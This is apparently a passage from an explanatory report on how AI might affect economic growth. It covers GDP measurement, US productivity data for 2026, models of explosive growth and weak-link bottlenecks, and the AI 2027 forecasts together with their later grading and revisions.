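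The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate excludes the automation of ideas, which could raise growth permanently. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while leaving out the most important channels. It argues that even a moderate shift toward research that relies on computing could double productivity growth.

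That is a strong objection to using Acemoglu's number as an upper limit on what AI can do. It's a weaker objection to his ten-year forecast, because new ideas take time to spread and someone still has to show that AI is producing enough of them. How AI research could accelerate growth, and what might stop it, is a separate question from how much money today's tools save.

### What GDP misses

Even a clear threshold is useful only if the data are good enough to test it. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* explains that the US national accounts have no line for AI, so researchers have to estimate its effect indirectly. Using its main model, the study finds that AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

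GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If you ask a free chatbot about your lease instead of paying a lawyer $200, you may be just as well off, but GDP is $200 lower until you spend the money on something else. Measured growth could therefore understate the benefits of AI. A bet on growth should still use GDP, since there is no agreed way to value free services.

GDP statistics can miss growth that comes from new and better products. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If people spend the same amount on AI this year as last year but get twice as much useful work from it, real output has doubled. If the price index misses the improvement, measured output will not grow. In a sector that makes up 5% of the economy, missing a quality improvement of 10% a year would hide half a percentage point of annual GDP growth, as much as the smallest threshold above.

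Statisticians can also make the opposite mistake and credit a product with more improvement than its users notice. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. The more useful those features are, the less of the increase is inflation. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen note that falling prices can also distort estimates of services output, because statisticians often infer that output from revenue.

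**Investment booms.** Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone has used it to produce anything. Suppose firms spend an extra $100 billion on US data centres, including $60 billion on imported chips. Imports don't count as US output, so GDP rises by $40 billion, even if the computers sit idle. This spending adds to growth the next year only if it rises again.

Soto and colleagues find that software, data centres and related equipment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. Productivity gains from major technologies have historically come years after the investment. A construction boom is therefore evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, not that AI has already made the economy more productive.

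**Revisions.** Early figures can change by more than the effect that people are looking for:

| 2026 figure (annual rate) | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, second quarter | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| GDP growth, third quarter | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Productivity growth, third quarter | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The second-quarter figures come from BEA's second and third estimates, published about a month apart. An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if a quarter's pace lasted all year, which makes revisions look larger. Still, a question with a 2% growth threshold for that quarter would have resolved differently depending on the release. A good question specifies which release will be used to resolve it and covers at least a full year.

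### US growth and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Gross domestic income, which measures the same economy by adding up incomes, grew by 4.4%, so the acceleration probably isn't a quirk of one data source. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending.

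But growth had been 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, which included the government shutdown, and a little over 2% in each of the next two quarters. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew by about 2.2%. Judged by the latest quarter alone, growth was above the postwar norm, but over the full year it was close to the ordinary forecast.

Productivity looks different depending on the baseline, too. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports these rates for labour productivity outside farming:

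| Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity has grown much faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but at almost exactly its long-run average rate. This is consistent with both the optimist's view that AI has helped end a slump and the sceptic's view that growth has merely returned to normal.

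So far, the timing favours the sceptic. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, told Yicai in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?", 2026) that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, which would be less than 0.1 points a year.

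Half a point is small compared with total growth, but it's most of the 0.66% that Acemoglu predicted for a whole decade. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Furman estimated labour productivity and Acemoglu estimated TFP. But if Furman's estimate is roughly right, a few more years of growing AI use could easily take the total past Acemoglu's forecast without bringing growth anywhere near 10%.

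The TFP data may be less encouraging. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD says that TFP did not drive the labour productivity gains of 2024 and 2025, and he calculates that TFP fell in early 2026.

Firms report little change. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise it by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Executives may be poor judges of both past and future effects, but their answers fit the small effect in the national data.

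The data by industry are mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Soto and colleagues compared broader groups of industries and found that those most exposed to AI had higher productivity growth, but that this pattern had been fairly consistent over time. Both findings could be right if AI's effects are still concentrated in a few activities, such as programming.

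A longer period would give a better test than any single quarter. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a $400 bet on how much US productivity will grow this decade, as Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes. A similar question about the next few years could be:

> Will US nonfarm business labour productivity grow by an average of at least 3% a year from the third quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2031, according to the revised figures BLS publishes in December 2031?

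This threshold is well above productivity growth in the current cycle and the average since 1947. Starting from an unusually strong quarter also makes it slightly harder to reach. A yes would be good evidence of unusually fast productivity growth, but causes other than AI could produce it. The case that AI was responsible would be much stronger if TFP also rose and if productivity accelerated most, relative to each industry's earlier trend, in the industries that use AI heavily.

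## Models of accelerating growth and what holds it back

The cost-saving formula treats AI as a cheaper way to do today's work. Economists model explosive growth by adding a feedback loop, in which machines either build more machines or do the research that improves them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of both kinds. Whether a loop speeds up or dies out depends on a few parameters, and most of the disagreement is about their values.

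### Machines that build machines

In an ordinary economy, investment alone can't keep output growing, because building more machines doesn't create more workers to use them. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26) but doubles the number that wear out each year. Eventually, replacing them uses up everything people save.

Now suppose machines can do all the work. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, so output is A × K, where K is the amount of capital and A is what each dollar of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at this rate:

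> g = s × A − d

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that people invest 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output. Each dollar of capital therefore produces $0.40 of output a year (A = 0.4), and growth under full automation is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. So full automation would not raise growth if a dollar of capital kept producing what it does today.

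| Output per dollar of capital (A) | Time for capital to produce its own cost | Growth if people invest 20% | Growth if people invest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 3% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 16 months | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 12 months | 15% | 35% |
| 1.75 | 7 months | 30% | 65% |

The result depends mainly on A. Saving matters too, but it cannot exceed 100% of output, while A has no obvious ceiling. With A at only 0.5, Korinek and Suh's limit of 18% growth requires investing at least 36% of output, even before replacing worn-out capital.

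As a rough example of A, a robot that works 6,000 hours a year at a job worth $20 an hour produces $120,000 a year. If the robot costs $60,000, including its share of the factory and power station behind it, A is 2 and the economy grows by 35% a year. If it costs $600,000, A is 0.2 and people don't invest enough to replace the robots that wear out. Both robots can do all human work, so you couldn't tell which economy you were in by testing ability alone.

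Growth speeds up if technology keeps raising A. If A starts at 0.4 and 20% of output is invested, growth passes 30% after about 75 years if A rises by 2% a year, or after about 16 years if it rises by 10% a year. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh the present against the future, saving wouldn't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, even if people saved less as they got richer.

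Wages tend to rise as an economy accumulates equipment, so robots can become worth using even if their price doesn't fall. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if equipment earns a third of income, a robot that replaces one worker is worth building once equipment per worker is worth half the robot's price. A $1 million robot would be worth building once there was $500,000 of equipment per worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not it is near.

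Land and minerals could hold growth back, since machines can't make more of them. If natural resources always earn a fixed share of income and machines do all the work, long-run growth equals the growth of technology divided by that share. US total factor productivity has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950. At that rate, output would grow by 24% a year with a resource share of 5%, and by 6% a year with a share of 20%. Today's share is below 5% and not clearly rising.

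If production can't do without a fixed amount of some resource, that resource's share of income rises until it limits everything else. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Rare-earth metals are widespread at low concentrations, so people could extract more of them with enough energy.

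### Machines that do research

The other loop runs through ideas. A common model of research is:

> growth of technology = c × (researchers)^λ ÷ (technology)^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. With human researchers, technology grows steadily only if their number does. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that λ/β is about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, so technology grows by 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 3%.

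If AI does the research, better technology can also produce more researchers. Suppose each doubling of technology doubles how many AI researchers a given budget can run. The extra researchers multiply the speed of progress by 2^λ, while harder ideas divide it by 2^β. The growth rate is therefore proportional to technology^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if

> λ/β > 1

This example assumes that λ = 0.5 and that the first doubling of technology takes a year. If λ/β is 1/3, the next three doublings take two, four and eight years, and progress keeps slowing. If λ/β is 5, they take about 9, 7 and 5 months. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take 4.1 years in total, which economists call a singularity. Since nothing real becomes infinite, a singularity means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

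The estimates that Trammell and Korinek collect fall on both sides of one:

| Field | λ/β | Does the loop accelerate on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | About 1/3 | No |
| Whole economy, adjusting for the falling average ability of researchers | About 3/5 | No |
| AI software | Above 1 | Yes |
| Computer chips | About 5 | Yes |

The adjustment in the second row matters because research has drawn in less able people as it has expanded. AI companies wouldn't have that problem, since they can run as many copies of their best model as they have computers for.

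The estimates for software and chips are probably too high for this purpose. They are calculated as if a field's own researchers produced all of its progress, but chip designers also benefited from advances in physics and materials. AI researchers may also have to wait for experiments that can't run in parallel, or for data that only the wider economy can generate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for making more chips.

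Automated research could cause a burst of growth even if λ/β is only 1/3. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has been doubling every ten months, which is a tenfold increase in under three years. But the long-run effect would be small. With a population growing by 1% a year, growth in technology would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

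In some models, competition limits growth instead. A company invests in a new product because it expects a few years of high profits before a rival's product replaces it. If AI research lets rivals catch up in weeks, the investment may not be worth making. Trammell and Korinek cite a model in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

### Several loops at once

Even if neither loop is strong enough alone, the two together can be. Suppose output is technology × K^α, where α is capital's share of income, and that people keep investing a steady share of output, so that capital grows as fast as output. Better technology then raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. The amount of capital ends up proportional to technology^(1/(1 − α)). If this capital also does the research, growth accelerates when

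> λ/(1 − α) > β

With λ/β at 1/3 and capital earning a third of income, the left side is only half the right side. If automation raised capital's share above two thirds, the left side would be larger, and growth would accelerate even on the pessimistic estimate for the whole economy, without machines having to do every job.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to an economy with many fields of research. Progress in one field can make research in the others more productive (technological feedback), and higher output pays for more research (economic feedback). Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

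A simplified case with two fields, software and chips, shows how the loops add up. Let r be λ/β in each field and f the share of its research tasks that AI does. Progress in either field gives both of them more AI researchers. Let m be the economic feedback, which is the percentage by which spending on computers rises each time the number of AI researchers grows by 1%. Growth is explosive if

> (f × r for software) + (f × r for chips) + m > 1

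Suppose AI does all software research, but r for software is only 0.8 (an invented figure), so software alone falls short of the threshold of 1. If r is 5 for chips, automating just 5% of chip research adds 0.25 and raises the total to 1.05, even with no economic feedback. A little automation can therefore matter a lot in a field where returns to research are high. Adding the contributions this way works only if research tasks can replace one another fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of one).

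In Davidson and colleagues' own simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the result is a singularity within six years. It depends on several assumptions:

- The automation is an input to the simulation, not a result. The six years start once AI has taken over software research, so they don't imply a date.
- The returns to research follow recent trends in AI progress. If ideas in software suddenly became much harder to find, the loop would be weaker.
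- Tasks that AI can't do don't hold research back for long. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, which leaves open how fast it will advance.

### The slowest task limits output

Jones and Tonetti build a model with the same kind of feedback but get much slower growth. In their model, every task is essential and no task can easily make up for a lack of another, so the slowest tasks are "weak links" that limit growth. Jones gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

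Suppose a company takes 100 days to make a product, with one step after another, and two of those days go on software. If AI makes the software step instantaneous, the product takes 98 days and the company can make 2% more of them a year (100/98 = 1.02). Further progress in software adds nothing. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 gives exactly this result. More generally, if tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

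> (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Infinite software (2% of GDP) | Infinite cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

The familiar claim that infinite software would add 2% to GDP is therefore true only at an elasticity of about 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper, which gives less than 1%. At that elasticity, infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would multiply output by only 3.6. Conversable Economist reports another of Jones's examples, in which GDP rises by 19% when AI takes over one half of all inputs. This matches the formula with an elasticity of 0.2.

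The main evidence for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks comes from studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. One review of many studies puts the average at 0.3, and recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves.

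Spending on computers also suggests that computing cannot easily replace other inputs. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were an easy substitute, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper, but the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

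### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain US growth since 1950. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

They then combined these figures with official productivity data and found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines raise output most when they can also be used for more tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to people hold output back.

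The 87% estimate is fragile. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, the yearly advantage of machines drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

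### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with a model in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen across US business, while in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | History continues | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
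| Yearly advantage of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |

Income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every essential task, or all but a vanishing fraction of them. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. But if past trends continue, the paths with and without those tasks look the same for the next 75 years, so growth data from this century couldn't show which path the economy was on.

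The historical simulation is also less reassuring than 2.5% growth makes it sound. In Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth is explosive if

> 0.5% + 1.43 × (share of remaining human tasks automated each year) > 3%

The 0.5% is how fast people improve, 1.43 is 1/(1 − 0.3), and 3% is the current growth rate. The two sides are equal when machines take over 1.75% of the remaining tasks a year. The historical rate is 1.7%, so the simulated economy is almost exactly on the boundary. Its growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but only after a very long time. Jones and Tonetti disagree with Davidson and colleagues more about when growth could take off than about whether it could.

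Jones and Tonetti are still revising the paper. Its January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), included only the historical simulation, in which income became infinite after about 178 years. The much earlier date of 2060 comes from the computer-industry simulation they added later.

| Version | Elasticity | Income above trend in 2060 if history continues | Growth in 2040 if everything improves like computers |
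|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 19% | Not simulated |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | Not given | 15% | 13% |

The May figures come from slides for a talk by Jones. The historical result has stayed modest throughout. But "Jones and Tonetti's forecast" for 2040 could mean anything from about 2% growth to 13%, so it's important to name both the version and the simulation.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

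Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links. Optimists usually reply that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a past in which no machine could learn to do most kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation. It argues that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030. Once the weak links are no longer human labour, it argues, the elasticity stops mattering, because machines, unlike workers, can be manufactured when they are in short supply.

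That's right if capital can do every essential task. The economy then grows at s × A − d, as in the first model. But the elasticity still affects A. If the last few jobs need extremely expensive robots, a dollar of capital produces little and growth may be slow. The elasticity also matters if energy or land becomes the new weak link. Bayesian Investor accepts that limits on energy could slow growth after 2030.

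The speed of automation may be a better objection than the elasticity. While capital keeps up and labour's share of income stays stable, Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that output per person grows by about 1.43 times the share of remaining human tasks automated each year, minus 0.1 points:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth in output per person | Share of today's human tasks automated after five years |
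|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 2.3% | 8% |
| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 5.9% | 19% |
| 10% | 14% | 39% |
| 21% | 30% | 65% |

With an elasticity of 0.2, the multiplier would be 1.25 instead of 1.43, and with 0.5 it would be 2. Over that range, the choice of elasticity changes growth by a factor of at most 1.6, while the automation rates in the table differ by a factor of 12. This is why bottlenecks matter less when automation is fast. People gradually move from tasks that machines can do to the few that remain, which strengthens each weak link until machines take it over too.

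Nobody has shown that automation will be that fast. Bayesian Investor's case relies on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones, and on robot hardware being an ordinary engineering problem. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones also cites self-driving cars. They are still spreading more than 20 years after a robot car won a desert race in 2005, which is a long time for a single task with an enormous market.

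### An adjustable model

People who disagree about these numbers can try their own in GATE, an integrated assessment model from Epoch AI (*GATE*, 2025). Climate economists use models of this kind to combine physical processes with economic ones. GATE combines investment in computers, progress in AI and growth in the wider economy.

Each year, the simulated economy divides its output between consumption and investment, and its computing power between training new AI systems and running existing ones. Research makes chips and software more efficient, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computers. Investing very quickly costs extra, whether in computers or other capital. This matters for the six-year singularity because an economy that had to double its chip factories every few months would incur these extra costs.

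GATE is most useful for locating a disagreement. Two people can enter their own assumptions, then swap one at a time until their growth paths match. If swapping the assumed cost of fast investment closes most of the gap, they disagree mainly about that cost, not about how capable AI will be. GATE can't be used to determine whose assumption is right, and a projection of 30% growth is no more reliable than the assumptions used to produce it.

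### Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on GATE, had already weighed the arguments on each side in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Their main argument for accelerating growth is that the economy has increasing returns to scale. If an economy doubles its workers and its capital, it can copy everything it does and double its output. It also has twice as many people looking for ideas, so output should eventually more than double. With λ/β at 1/3, for example, doubling the researchers eventually improves technology by 26%, and output rises by a factor of about 2.5. Today's economies can't exploit this because the human population grows slowly. If AI can replace workers, companies can expand the workforce by building computers and robots.

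Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. The ones that kept them from being more confident were:

- **Regulation.** Governments could ban AI from many jobs or restrict the building of data centres and power stations. They would also have a strong reason not to. A country growing by 30% a year would overtake one ten times its size that was growing by 2% in under ten years.
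- **Physical bottlenecks.** Energy, materials or slow experiments could limit output even if labour were unlimited.
- **The pace of automation.** If AI takes over the last tasks slowly, the extra growth is spread over many decades and may never reach 30% in any year.

They also doubted that anyone knows the value of abilities far beyond the human level. If that value is very large, it could make up for some of the bottlenecks.

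Like other joint forecasts about AI, these odds don't show which objection would be responsible if explosive growth never came.

### What would separate the two camps

GDP growth is a poor early test because both camps expect fairly ordinary growth until automation is far advanced. The best measure is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. This share starts at 1.7% in Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation, while explosive growth needs about 21%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI rises from 1.4% to 30% by 2030, which would mean AI taking over roughly 8–10% of the remaining work each year. Even this figure overstates automation, since it includes work that people do with AI's help.

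ChatGPT's estimates of past automation aren't a good basis for a bet. A better test would fix the list of tasks in advance:

> In December 2031, will machines working without human involvement do at least 30% of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from those US workers did in 2026, according to an agreed panel of auditors?

Machines would be doing about 8% of the tasks at the historical rate, 19% at the computer industry's rate, and 65% at the rate needed for explosive growth. With 1,000 tasks, sampling error is only two or three percentage points either way, so the result would clearly favour one side. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how finely to divide jobs into tasks, because machines might take over "mark the homework" while "teach a class" stays human for decades.

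A low figure would count heavily against Bayesian Investor's forecast, but less against Davidson and colleagues, because in their simulation AI does only 5% of the work outside software when growth takes off. Trammell and Korinek warn that an explosion that starts in research might give almost no warning in ordinary economic data. To test for that kind of explosion, auditors would need a second list of tasks from inside AI companies and a record of whether software improves faster as AI does more of the research. If AI did nearly all of the research for several years and software progress did not speed up, λ/β for software would probably be below one.

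## How scenarios are built and what they can show

The growth models depend heavily on how fast machines take over work, but nobody can infer that speed from past data. Scenario writers instead choose one or more possible paths and work out what would follow. They may write a story with dated events, a few futures to plan for, or a set of scenarios graded from mild to severe.

### AI 2027, a dated story

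*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might progress from mid-2025 onwards. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and by the end of 2027 its systems outperform all humans at all tasks. The race to build more powerful AI continues in one ending and slows down in the other.

The team wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They consider the story much less certain after that, because in it AI makes AI research much faster from 2027.

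The key date is when a "superhuman coder" arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer using 5% of its computing power.

One of their two methods uses METR's "time horizon", which measures the tasks AI can do by how long they take people. In March 2025, AI could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. They then had to judge how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and whether the doublings would get faster. Their central estimates give these dates:

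| Time horizon needed | Doublings | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The simulations also allow for uncertainty in these inputs, for the time needed to make the system cheap and fast, and for AI's help with research.

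In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1), and AI would reach any time horizon, even a million years, by December 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this kind of acceleration a 40–45% chance, so their early dates depended partly on a formula that could hardly produce late dates.

Their other method is to estimate when AI will master a set of AI research tasks, then add time for it to learn to handle the difficulties of real work, such as huge codebases and vague instructions.

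The time-horizon method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. After they considered factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. When the team began writing in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, and the story roughly follows that timeline. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though the team still considered 2027 the most likely single year. The median can be later than the most likely year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI comes before 2027, a 20% chance that it comes in 2027, and a 70% chance spread thinly over later decades. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers made the team's change of mind look bigger than it was by comparing its old most likely year with newer median-based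 dates.

The timeline assumes no major catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. Lifland and Jurkovic derived the superhuman coder's arrival date from their models, but much of the rest, such as how China's leaders respond, reflects the writers' judgement. If there is still no superhuman coder at the end of 2027, the story will have been too fast. That wouldn't refute Lifland's forecast, because his 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

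### Grading the story

AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%.

| In the story | In reality |
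|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| China merges its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About four months behind on one index |
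| The leading company can keep out top cybercrime groups by mid-2026 | Not achieved by August 2026 |

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, at least as measured by the team's chosen survey.

The overall percentage depends on how you average. In the February grading, averaging by category gave about 65%, but the median of the 15 individual predictions was 84%. The team averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it didn't want those to dominate.

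A figure for pace also assumes that the world is following the story's path, only slower or faster. At 65% of the predicted pace, for example, the 21 months from the story's publication to January 2027 become 32 months, so AI would fully automate coding around the end of 2027. But a figure for pace can't account for an event that never happens, such as China's merger. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, has a similar problem because none of its six labels, which include "Behind" and "Not Yet Testable", simply means "wrong".

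Several other predictions are for the end of 2026. In the story, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion, the stock market has risen 30% over the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The protest is easy to check, but the stock market prediction needs a named index. AI also takes some jobs and creates others in the story, which is too vague to test.

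### Revising the dates

The team moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | AI fully automates coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |

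Here AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the last two rows describe an easier milestone. The later dates came partly from a new model in which AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. Lifland and Jurkovic also found a bug in their original code that had made the median about nine months too early.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the dates much earlier. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

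Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a METR investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind") reports that scores on an index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current increase in speed. By that estimate, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues say this is five months ahead of the scenario.

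The estimate is fragile, though. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR got speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of the speedup, AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.08 and 2.5 times the earlier rate. METR also removed from the public report its specific evidence against one rival explanation, faster growth in computing power.

The forecasters' model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They therefore kept only the simulated futures in which it happened, and the median date in those was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the matching futures is the right way to update if the model is sound. But a result so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the simulations they kept may be wrong too. Lifland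 and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

### Korinek's three futures for planning

Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, argued for preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence. In an October 2024 lecture, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, he presented three scenarios and gave each a probability of more than 10%:

| Scenario | Date of AGI | What would rule it out |
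|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | None given | AGI arrives |
| Baseline | Within 20 years, after gradual progress | No AGI by October 2044, or AGI within five years |
| Aggressive | Within 3–5 years | No AGI by October 2029 |

Korinek compares his business-as-usual scenario to the internet boom. He defines AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task that people do, so someone would still have to specify a test for AGI before the dates could be used to check the scenarios.

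Korinek gives each of the three scenarios a probability of "more than 10%". Business as usual could therefore have a probability of 11%, or of 79% if the other two have a little over 10% each. Two people could accept all of Korinek's probabilities and still disagree about which scenario is most likely.

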